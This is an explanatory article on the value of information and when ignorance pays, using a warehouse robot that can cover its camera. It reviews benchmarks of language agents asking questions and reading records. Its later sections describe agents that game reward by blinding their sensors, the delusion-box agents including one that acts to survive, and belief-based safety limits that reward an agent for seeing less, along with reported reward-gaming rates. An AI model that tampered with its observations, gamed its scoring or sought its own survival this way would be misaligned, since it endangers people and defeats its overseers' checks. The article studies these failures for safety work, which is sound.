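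Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also describe how people escape such errors by accident, when something they were watching for another reason is too surprising. The robot would escape this way, but only by hitting people about once in 50 crossings when it expected once in 1000. The detector could have revealed the error first. With a clear lens, it would raise an alarm in 6.7% of crossings when the robot expected 5.1%, and the difference would become noticeable within about 1000 crossings. With the lens covered, the actual rate would be 30.6% and the expected rate 30.0%, and noticing the difference would take about 26,000 crossings.

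A robot may never discover an error in the other direction. If it believes the probability is 0.05, it would take the detour even if the clear camera gave no warning, so it considers the camera worthless and covers it to save 1 unit. It then takes the detour every time and never finds out how often the aisle was empty. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot loses 5 per crossing, less the unit saved, when it could have lost 2.335.

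Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact without using probabilities. Their measure, minimax regret, is the most that the safest plan can lose because the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. The robot's safest plan is the detour, which loses 5 units more than driving through when the aisle is empty. By this measure, a perfect view would therefore be worth up to 5 units, whatever the robot believed. The drawback is that the robot would value checking just as highly in an aisle where someone appears once in a million crossings.

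### Later decisions

A robot usually covers its lens before it needs to see. It saves time immediately but bears the loss later, so a robot that discounts the future gives the loss less weight. Suppose it must decide whether to lift the crate in the loading bay, 20 steps before the aisle, with no chance to lower it on the way. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the clear view is worth 0.95²⁰ × 2.665, or about 0.96. The robot will therefore lift the crate to save 1 unit, even though its belief and model are correct.

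A short planning horizon has a similar effect when the damage lasts. Suppose the robot can save 10 units by squeezing past a shelf that will scratch its lens, leaving it permanently as poor as the covered one. The robot will lose an extra 2.665 units on every later crossing. A robot that plans three crossings ahead counts a loss of about 8 units and accepts the scratch, while one that plans four ahead counts 10.7 and goes around the shelf. Over 1000 crossings, the robot would lose 2665 units because of the scratch.

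Planning only one step ahead can also make an agent give up on looking too early. Suppose the lens is already covered, but the robot can stop and look more than once, and the detector's errors are independent between looks. One reading without an alarm lowers the probability of a person to 0.0115, two lower it to 0.0066, and three lower it to 0.0038, which is below the break-even point of 0.005. One or two looks therefore don't reduce the expected loss, so a robot that evaluated each look separately would never take the first. Three looks reduce the expected loss from 5 to about 4.6. If each look adds 0.1 to the loss and the robot takes the detour at the first alarm, it looks 2.2 times on average, and its expected loss is still about 0.19 lower than if it hadn't looked.

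*The Value of Sequential Information* describes how an observation gains value when it also helps an agent decide whether to make more observations. The value of knowing one fact can also depend on which other facts the agent knows. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans shared rides for passengers, and an unrecorded rule limits each ride to 25 minutes. Learning the rule makes no difference to an agent that otherwise knows only the records. But if the agent already knows all the other unrecorded facts, not knowing the rule could make its plan 14% worse than the best one.

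The simplest way to represent an irreversible harm is to give it a larger loss, but this doesn't always make looking more valuable. The robot's clear camera has value only when the loss from a collision is between about 19 and 2330 units. If a soft bumper reduced the loss to 10, the robot would drive through even after an alarm. The larger the loss, the more evidence the robot has to gather before any of it is useful. If the loss were 5000, a single look would be worthless, because the robot would take the detour even after silence. The remaining risk would carry an average loss of 10.7 units, compared with 5 for the detour. Two silent looks would reduce that average to about 1.1 units, and the robot could drive through.

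Looking first matters less when someone can correct a mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous questions, making the assistant's answer final in one version and letting the user correct it in another. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking a clarifying question with the value of answering and perhaps being corrected. When corrections were possible, REVOIR with a small language model needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, while the other methods needed more.

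### The difficulty of calculating it

The robot's camera has two readings, so its table has two columns. A table for 20 such detectors would have more than a million, one for each combination of readings. Krause and Guestrin (2009) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that calculating the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. This holds even for Naive Bayes models, where the observations are independent once the hidden state is known. Choosing the best set of observations is harder still. But they found an efficient exact method for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, such as the temperature at one sensor over a day. For several correlated sensors, the problem is again intractable.

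Planning over time adds difficulty. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that when an agent sees the state only partially, no algorithm can always find a policy that maximises discounted reward over an infinite horizon, even approximately. With a finite horizon, the best policy can take exponential space to write down.

These are worst cases, and good sensors make planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) shows that when different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different observations, a near-optimal policy takes only quasipolynomial space, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proves a similar result under a weaker condition that is also easier to check. Covering the lens shrinks the gap between the alarm rates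 in the robot's two states from 0.85 to 0.30, which makes the states harder to distinguish. An agent that degrades its observations may therefore also make its own planning problem harder.

In practice, designers use approximations, and each has a drawback. The most common approximation is to consider one observation at a time. Krause and Guestrin note that this has no performance guarantee in general, and the example of the robot with the covered lens shows why.

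Another approximation is to choose the observation that reduces uncertainty the most, ignoring what the agent will do with the information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain. When the assistant's answer was final, the two were almost equally accurate using GPT-5.4-mini, but REVOIR asked considerably fewer questions.

A third approach uses past runs to learn when looking helped. But a single run in which the agent looked doesn't show what would have happened if it hadn't. *ToolGate* (2026), which decides whether an agent that works with images should make a proposed tool call, was therefore trained on an approximate label for which calls had been decisive.

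The difficulty of calculating the exact value of a view is a weak reason to ignore it, because any rule for using an observation, even a crude one, gives a lower bound on what the observation is worth. If designers can use simulation to estimate the robot's loss from detouring on every alarm, they can compare it with the loss from always detouring. When the difference is larger than the time saved by lifting the crate, the robot should keep the crate low, whatever the exact value of the view. The bound still depends on a realistic estimate of how often people are in the aisle.

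### Deciding when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language agents that can ask their users questions. A language model first gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each possible question, it predicts the likely answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and works out how much better its best action would become. It then asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, or acts if no question has a positive net gain. To keep the calculation manageable, the method looks only one question ahead and uses questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

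Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on four kinds of task. The agent had to guess an animal out of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, pick a flight for a user, or shop online from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 points, and a correct animal guess was worth 1. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each setting. Their method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

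The exceptions are informative. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

An agent with accurate estimates asks a question only when it expects the answer to raise its score by more than asking lowers it, so on average it should do at least as well as an agent that never asks. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

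Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had similar success with household tasks, in which an agent cooks for a user whose preferences it doesn't know. Given examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In their question-answering tests, models without an explicit calculation rarely asked for clarification, and giving them more time to reason generally made them ask less.

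More recent models still have trouble telling which facts are worth asking about. Tang and colleagues paired facts that would change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that would not. They tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 43 planning tasks. Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. This small difference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which a solver could find the exact best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 questions per task on these 17 and learned only 37% of the facts that would have changed its plan.

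## When not looking is the better choice

Looking does no harm on average if it takes no time or other resources and leaves the agent's options unchanged, and if the agent then makes the best choice by the same values. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may do better not to look.

The simplest exception is when looking takes time or energy. Reading the robot's covered camera is useless, so if it takes even a moment, the robot should not bother. Field and Bonsall (2018), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, apply this to animals. If only one action would let an animal survive, or if there are no predators around to detect, keeping watch uses energy and gains nothing. They suggest that animals may have evolved to shut out their surroundings at such times, and that the vital functions of sleep came later.

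### When others react to what an agent knows

Suppose one farmer will harvest 160 sacks of corn in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, and a neighbour will harvest the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before anyone knows the weather, the two can agree to share equally, which guarantees each of them 100 sacks. If someone publishes a perfect forecast first, the farmer who is about to harvest 160 has no reason to share. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of 160 or 40 sacks is only as good as a certain 80, so, judged before it is published, the forecast makes each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 20 sacks.

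The general result comes from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), in which he concluded that a community of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. The timing is essential, because a forecast published after the farmers had agreed to share would do no harm. If the farmers could still change what they planted, an early forecast would have some value, which they would have to weigh against the lost insurance. A farmer who was the only one to learn the weather, and kept quiet, could profit from it.

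Ignorance can also help in bargaining. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) gives the example of a union leader who chooses not to poll the members about management's first offer. Management then can't be sure how little the workers would accept.

A robot could gain in the same way if a forklift driver waits for any robot whose camera is visibly covered but drives ahead of one that can see her. Covering the camera then gets the robot across the junction sooner. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) argues against comparing two such situations as separate games. He places both in one larger game and shows that a player who alone receives better information can't be worse off in equilibrium. If the driver can't tell whether the camera is covered, she behaves the same way in both cases, and the robot does at least as well with a clear view. Covering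 the camera therefore helps the robot only because the driver knows it can't see.

### When a later decision maker has different priorities

Even an agent on its own may have reason to avoid information if it can't trust its later choices. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a person deciding how much to consume of something that may harm them later. The person can learn about the harm for free, but has time-inconsistent preferences, so tomorrow they will want something different from what they now want for tomorrow. If they can't commit to future choices, they may stop learning, because finding out that the harm is moderate could lead their later self to consume more than their present self would like. Carrillo and Mariotti show that every equilibrium in which the person stops learning is better for their successive selves than the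 one in which they learn everything.

The robot has the same problem if one program plans its route and another drives it. Suppose the planner counts a collision as a loss of 1000 units, but the driving program counts it as only 300. The driving program then drives through whenever the probability of a person is below 5/300, or about 0.017. With no camera, the probability is 0.02, so the robot takes the detour and loses 5 units. With the covered camera, silence lowers the probability to about 0.012, so the robot drives through. By the planner's count, the expected loss with the covered camera is 9.5 units, compared with 5 units with no camera.

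The planner would therefore be right to switch off a covered camera. But with a clear camera, the driving program makes the same choices the planner would, and the expected loss is 2.335. Designers can also correct the driving program's figure for a collision, which removes the reason for ignorance. People find it harder to change their later preferences.

People also avoid information because of how it would make them feel. Value-of-information calculations assign utility only to outcomes, but knowing something can be unpleasant in itself. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered people free herpes tests. For the less serious type of the virus, 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result, and 16% did so for the more serious type. A robot that only minimises losses from collisions and detours has no such reason to avoid information.

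### An assistant that hides part of a list

An agent may sometimes help another decision maker by hiding something. Emmons and colleagues study games in which a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome but each sees only part of the situation. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) had already identified a class of games, including games with a shared payoff, in which more information benefits everyone. But the players in those games all act once and at the same time, while Emmons and colleagues let the assistant act first and change what the human sees.

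In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a human wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She asks for a list of available versions, some of which won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones will work, but it can only remove entries from the list before she sees it. If there are two versions and only one works, she has an even chance of choosing correctly from the full list, and is certain to choose correctly if the assistant removes the other version. Emmons and colleagues prove that in this game, every optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant requires the assistant to hide entries.

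The human does better with a list that is missing one entry than with the full list, which seems to contradict the theorem. The full list is more informative, since anyone who had it could delete that entry.

Comparing whole policies resolves the contradiction. If the human knows only that someone removed version 3, she learns nothing from the removal. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer from the remaining entries which ones will. Producing this filtered list from the full list requires knowing which versions are compatible, so the filtering policy is not a garbling of the policy of showing everything.

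Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with the human's observations. To construct it, they look at each step at the assistant's policies that still allow the best possible result, and choose the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average. If another policy had the same effects on the state and the rewards but gave her strictly more information, she could add noise to her observations in her head and act exactly as before, so that policy would also be optimal. But it would leave her less uncertain than the chosen policy does, which contradicts how that policy was chosen. The theorem therefore holds for the human and the assistant as a team.

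The assistant needs to hide entries only because it has private knowledge it can't share. Emmons and colleagues show that if it could send messages freely, or if it knew nothing that the human didn't, some optimal solution would involve no hiding. The same reasoning applies to a single agent if its earlier steps take the role of the assistant and its later steps take the role of the human. An agent that remembers everything it has observed never needs to hide anything from itself, but one with limited memory can benefit from choosing what to leave out, provided the choice reflects what matters later.

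These results assume that the human responds optimally. In another example, she chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives the difference in value. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If the manual shows a difference of only 1, she chooses the wrong setting 27% of the time. Her expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so a helpful assistant should provide the summary.

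### When reading a record removes an option

Looking can also change what an agent can do afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models notice this, using 60 short stories about time travel. In each story, the agent has a goal and can read two or three records, one at a time. It then travels back in time once, usually to make a single change. Under the ordinary rule, reading only provides information. Under the lock rule, whatever the agent has read stays true, so any change that would contradict it fails. The two versions of each prompt differ only in the paragraph that states the rule.

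In one story, a troupe can perform a dragon dance only if the dragon's head was on its van and the troupe goes to the right gate. The head had a 30% chance of being on the van, but the agent can go back and load it. A parade notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. Under the lock rule, the agent should read the notice, leave the photo unread, and load the head. This plan is certain to succeed. Looking at the photo first would reduce the chance of success to 30%, because there is a 70% chance that the agent would see the head in the hall and then be unable to load it.

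The stories belong to three families:

- In 30 stories, the agent should leave one record, the trap, unread. Reading it first and then playing perfectly reduces the average chance of success from 90% to 41%.
- In 15 stories, the agent must read a key record, which doesn't lock anything it needs to change. An agent that never reads succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 96% for the best policy. Reading everything is almost as bad, at 51%, because most of these stories also contain a trap.
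- In 15 stories, the key record locks a fact but is still worth reading. Never reading gives a 51% chance of success, compared with 90% for the best policy.

The stories are small enough for a program to work through every possibility, so Zhang could calculate the best action at each step and how much each mistake reduced the chance of success. Five models played each story 12 times under each version of the prompt, for a total of 20,520 episodes.

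The table shows the results for the 30 stories in which the agent should leave the trap unread. All figures are percentages of episodes.

| Model | Read the trap, ordinary rule | Read the trap, lock rule | Succeeded, lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 45 |
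| Best policy | – | 0 | 91 |

Every model except the much older GPT-4o-mini played almost perfectly under the ordinary rule, but only DeepSeek Flash stayed close to the best policy under the lock rule. Sonnet read the trap more often when doing so was harmful than when it was harmless.

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. When the trap locked a change they needed, Haiku attempted that change in only 5% of cases and Luna in 2%. Sonnet attempted it in 39%, but almost always said the attempt would fail. The models' mistake was not applying the rule before they read. In a story about framing some scrolls, Haiku worked out that travelling immediately would succeed about 60% of the time, and that it would certainly fail if a photo showed the scrolls unframed. It then looked at the photo, which reduced its chance of success to 30%. In the same story, DeepSeek Flash reasoned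 that looking could only hurt, and it travelled immediately.

Under the lock rule, the four newer models still read the harmless key record in 89–100% of episodes in the 15 stories that had one. They also read nearly all the key records that locked a fact but were worth reading. However, Luna and Sonnet read a harmful record in about a quarter of the episodes with a harmless key record.

Zhang then tried three kinds of reminder. One was a single sentence after the rule, explaining that "reading a record can make some changes impossible." Another put the same reminder under every record, including the harmless ones. The last was a note under each record naming the fact it would lock, if any. These are the percentages of episodes in which the models read the trap:

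| Model | No reminder | One sentence after the rule | Same reminder on every record | Note naming the locked fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 27 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 71 | 70 | 81 |

The general reminder on every record worked as well as the specific notes, so the newer models could work out for themselves what each record would lock, but they needed prompting to do so. The reminder did not put them off reading in general, since Haiku, Luna and Sonnet still read the record they needed in at least 95% of episodes in the trap stories that contained one. Zhang did not test this reminder in the stories where a record locks a fact but is worth reading, and it might make models too cautious there.

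### What the time-travel rule can show about ordinary tools

Only one paragraph of the prompt changes, so the experiment can separate the effect of the lock rule from that of everything else in the story. This is good evidence that a model can understand the consequences of reading something and still fail to consider them before reading it.

The exact percentages mean much less. When Zhang reworded the lock rule without changing its content, Sonnet's rate of reading the trap rose from 56% to 77%, while Luna's fell from 39% to 25%. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped write and check the stories, and no human has validated them yet.

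Ordinary tools can have similar effects. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. But tools rarely come with a description of these effects, so an agent would first have to discover them, which the experiment doesn't test. Most files are safe to open, so these results don't justify discouraging agents from reading in general. The models erred by looking too much, which is little evidence of whether they would avoid a warning that might stop their task.

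Zhang suggests putting reminders in each tool's description instead of stating them once in an agent's general instructions. This is untested, and Zhang notes that hints about the effects of tools made no measurable difference in another benchmark.

### A test for justified ignorance

One way to judge a decision not to look is to ask whether the agent would still make it if its objective counted all the harm that could result, including harm to others. The agent in the dragon story would still leave the photo unread, and the assistant would still shorten the list of software. The robot saves time by making the forklift driver wait, so its ignorance is justified only if that time is worth more than the time and safety she loses.

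People often seem to fail this test. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many experiments and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. This reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. The paper also found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly and still think well of themselves.

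People can also use ignorance as an excuse for harming themselves. In an experiment in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. These participants seem to have avoided information in order to eat more, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer avoids it in order to consume less. The fact that someone chose not to look therefore doesn't show whether they were right to.

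How people respond to information they preferred to avoid can help explain why they avoided it. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* reports that people who preferred to avoid free evidence about farming practices responded particularly strongly when they received it, although the effect disappeared within two weeks. The information was relevant to their choices, so they can't have avoided it because it was useless to them.

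Suppose the robot's objective counts only 100 of the 1000 units lost in a collision, because someone else bears the rest. The robot then values the clear camera at about 1.5 units, so it lifts the crate to save 2 units. If its objective counted the full loss, it would value the clear camera at 2.665 units and keep the crate low, so its ignorance is unjustified under the test.

The test also needs realistic probabilities. A robot that wrongly believes people are almost never in the aisle may cover its camera even if its objective counts every unit of harm. Whoever applies the test should use the best available estimate of the risk, which may differ from the agent's own.

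What the agent does after declining to look also matters. If lifting the crate saved 3 units, a robot that counted the full loss and one that counted only 100 units would both lift it, and both would be right to. The first robot would then take the detour every time, and nobody would get hurt. The second would wrongly drive through, hitting someone in 20 of every 1000 crossings.

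## Objectives and safety rules that reward not seeing

Many objectives leave out some of the harm an agent can cause, because their designers can only score what a sensor records. An agent can then improve its score by making the sensor record less. Safety rules that depend on what the agent believes can also reward it for perceiving less.

### Rewards computed from observations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its designers want the office to be clean, but the robot can check this only through its own camera, so they reward it for seeing no messes. The robot can then earn the full reward by closing its eyes. It could also cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who might tell it about new ones. If the designers instead reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, it could make messes in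 order to clean them.

The robot that closes its eyes is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can't make the world look better on average by covering its camera, because that result concerns a correctly updated belief and this robot's reward depends on the raw image. If the office has four messes on average, a robot with its eyes closed sees none but still expects four if its belief is correct. A reward that subtracted the expected number of messes would therefore give the robot no credit for closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues note that there is always a reward, defined on actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective, but that it often depends on long stretches of history and is too hard to use in practice.

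Some common safeguards don't help here. Capping the reward stops an agent from chasing implausibly high scores, but a robot with its eyes closed earns only what it would earn in a clean office, so the cap never affects it. Combining several rewards helps only if no single action can corrupt them all, and blocking a camera would corrupt every reward that relies on it. Amodei and colleagues also suggest trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor, such as a lens cap that this robot can close but never needs to. A capable agent might recognise the trap and choose a less obvious way to block its view.

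Current models differ greatly in how often they exploit flaws in their scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. Across 25 scenarios in 11 environments, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates include tampering with the scorer and crossing forbidden boundaries, so they don't show how often an agent would interfere with its own perception.

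### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the most extreme case, in which an agent can replace its observations with anything. Every observation from the real environment passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an action in the real environment and a program for the box to run.

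Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents, each of which weighs every computable environment consistent with its history. The agents differ in their objectives and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, as early as possible | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
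| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out by some distant time | Avoids using it consistently |

The agents can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the reinforcement-learning agent would get without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every environment that has no box. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box by the time P reaches about 0.67, while one that averages 0.9 may not use it until P reaches about 0.91.

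The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, it will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. These observations are consistent with every environment that contains a delusion box, so, unlike real observations, they can't help the agent work out which of those environments it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as arguments, not full proofs.

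This agent behaves as its designers intended only because they intended it to learn. Nothing in its objective would make it deliver a crate or avoid hitting someone. Adding a reward for learning to another objective would encourage the agent to look, but it could still gain from faking the rest of its reward.

Some agents can use the box and still see their environment. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward signal and leave the rest of the observation intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they would have seen.

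Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code, so that the agent can effectively die. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It sets its reward to the maximum and watches for threats to itself. This motive would not make a robot look for a person kneeling in an aisle, because that person is no threat to the robot.

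### Penalties the agent doesn't see

An agent may also stop seeing its reward without replacing it with a false one. Parisi and colleagues introduced a model of this in 2024, the monitored Markov decision process. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) develops it further. The environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The agent's actions can affect the monitor, for example by pressing a button or entering an area with sensors. The agent's objective is the sum of all the rewards, including those it doesn't see, so its task stays the same if a supervisor who gives the rewards goes home.

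In this model an agent can be right to leave the monitor off. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that has to reach the rightmost cell of a row. It can press a button to see its rewards, but is penalized for pressing it. The agent has to press the button to learn where the reward is. Once it knows, it should go there without pressing the button again.

A learning algorithm that counts missing penalties as zero can favor a policy that blocks the robot's camera. Suppose the robot with the crate loses 1000 units only when its camera records a collision, and a clear camera records every one. If the robot keeps the lens clear and takes the detour after an alarm, its average recorded loss is 2.335 units per crossing. If it blocks the lens completely and always drives through, it still hits someone in 2% of crossings, but the camera records nothing. The algorithm would give this second policy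 a perfect score, although its true average loss is 20 units per crossing.

A better algorithm treats the missing penalty as unknown and estimates it. The true reward depends only on what happens in the environment, so the robot can use what it learned while it could see. If it has sometimes driven through with a clear lens, regardless of the detector, it has seen that this loses about 20 units on average and can apply that figure to crossings with the lens blocked. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind and notes as a weakness that the agent must observe the reward for every combination of state and action.

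When a reward can never be observed, Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm assumes it is the lowest possible. They illustrate this with an agent that can move up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see. The agent rules out going left, even if there is treasure there. Assuming the worst too early could also discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so the algorithm alternates between pursuing reward and trying to observe rewards it hasn't seen. It learned faster than an earlier method on four dozen benchmarks.

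These guarantees hold only if the monitor is truthful and the agent sees the full state of the environment. A truthful monitor can hide a reward but can't replace it with a false one the way the delusion box does. The second condition means the model covers a robot that doesn't know its penalty, but not one that doesn't know whether someone is in the aisle.

### Safety limits on the agent's belief

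A designer might try to prevent collisions by allowing the robot to drive through only if it believes the probability of a person is at most 0.03. Suppose the robot always obeys this rule, updates its belief correctly, and otherwise minimises only the time it loses on detours, which is 5 units each. It can keep the lens clear, cover part of it by holding the crate high, or block it completely. The table illustrates the resulting incentive for this hypothetical robot, ignoring any time saved by lifting the crate.

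| Lens | Time lost, limit 0.03 | Collisions per 1000 crossings, limit 0.03 | Time lost, limit 0.01 | Collisions per 1000 crossings, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 2 | 0.335 | 2 |
| Partly covered | 1.53 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

With the limit at 0.03, the robot scores best by blocking the lens. Its belief then stays at 0.02, so the rule always lets it drive through without losing time. With a clear lens, an alarm raises its belief to 0.27 and forces a detour. Blocking the lens raises the probability of a collision from 0.002 to 0.02 per crossing. Partly covering the lens scores worse than blocking it or leaving it clear, because it causes many false alarms, each of which raises the robot's belief to 0.039, which is over the limit. If the limit were 0.04, partly covering the lens would be enough to avoid every detour.

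With the limit at 0.01, the same robot prefers a clear lens. Without a clear view, its belief stays at 0.02, which is over the limit, so it has to take the detour every time. When the clear camera detects nothing, the belief falls below the limit, so the robot can usually drive through.

The preference reverses because looking can move the robot's belief above or below 0.02, though the average over possible results stays at 0.02. If 0.02 is below the limit, the robot is already allowed to drive through, so looking can only remove that permission. If 0.02 is above the limit, the robot isn't allowed through yet, and looking can only help it get permission.

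This doesn't contradict the theorem that a free look never does harm on average, because the rule removes the option of driving through after an alarm. The robot also complies with the rule, since it never drives through when the probability is above 0.03, but the rule gives it no incentive to stay further below that limit.

With a lower limit, the problem still occurs in quieter aisles. If someone is present in only 5 of 1000 crossings, a robot with a limit of 0.01 can still drive through with its lens blocked. A clear lens would make the robot detour in about 5.4% of crossings, losing 0.27 units on average, but would reduce collisions from 5 to 0.5 per 1000 crossings.

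A designer could instead limit the probability of a collision under the robot's whole plan, calculated before it looks. Looking then never removes an option, because any plan acceptable without the camera is still acceptable with it. But if the limit is 0.01, a robot whose only objective is to save time will use all of it. The robot will drive through whenever the clear camera raises no alarm, which uses 0.002 of the limit, and also after 44% of alarms, when the probability that a person is there is 0.27.

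Adding the old limit of 0.03 on the robot's belief would stop it from driving through after alarms. However, it could then use the same allowance by blocking its lens in a random 44% of crossings, which would reduce its average time loss from 0.335 to about 0.19 units. As long as the objective counts only time, the robot has a reason to take any risk the rules allow.

### Shields that consider every possible state

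A shield blocks actions that a safety rule forbids. The shields that Carr and colleagues tested ignore probabilities and track only which states the agent could be in, given everything it has done and observed. They allow an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it will still have a way to avoid every forbidden state with certainty and eventually reach its goal. To build such a shield, designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

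Under this kind of rule, an agent can't gain permission by staying ignorant, because it can't drive through an aisle unless it can rule out a person there. Suppose a robot has a detector that never misses anyone but raises a false alarm in 5% of empty aisles. With the detector blocked, the robot always takes the detour and loses 5 units. With a clear view, it takes the detour in only 69 of 1000 crossings and loses 0.345 units on average. Looking saves it an average of 4.655 units per crossing, so it has a reason to look even if its objective counts only time.

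Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six small simulated worlds, where agents had to avoid traps, patrolling robots or running out of energy. The table shows how often an agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, broke the safety rule. The figures are averages over the six worlds for 5000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
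|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3153 | 1023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two settings, the agent trained with a shield for its first 1000 episodes. The difference between them suggests that an agent can learn to rely on a shield without learning why the shield blocks an action. Giving an agent the list of possible states without the shield sometimes helped it learn faster, but the agent still broke the rule.

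The shields also sped up learning in some worlds. In one maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average.

One of the worlds, Evade, shows how a shield can lead an agent to look. The agent has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot that it can see only at close range. Instead of moving, it can scan the whole grid. At one point in an example run, the shield blocks moves to the south and east because the robot might be there. The agent then scans, which narrows down where the robot could be. But the shield never requires a scan. Earlier in the same run, it blocks only the move south, and the agent goes east without scanning. Agents moving at random reached the door in about 8% of episodes with the shield and 1% without it, and the shield improved the trained agent's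 reward only slightly.

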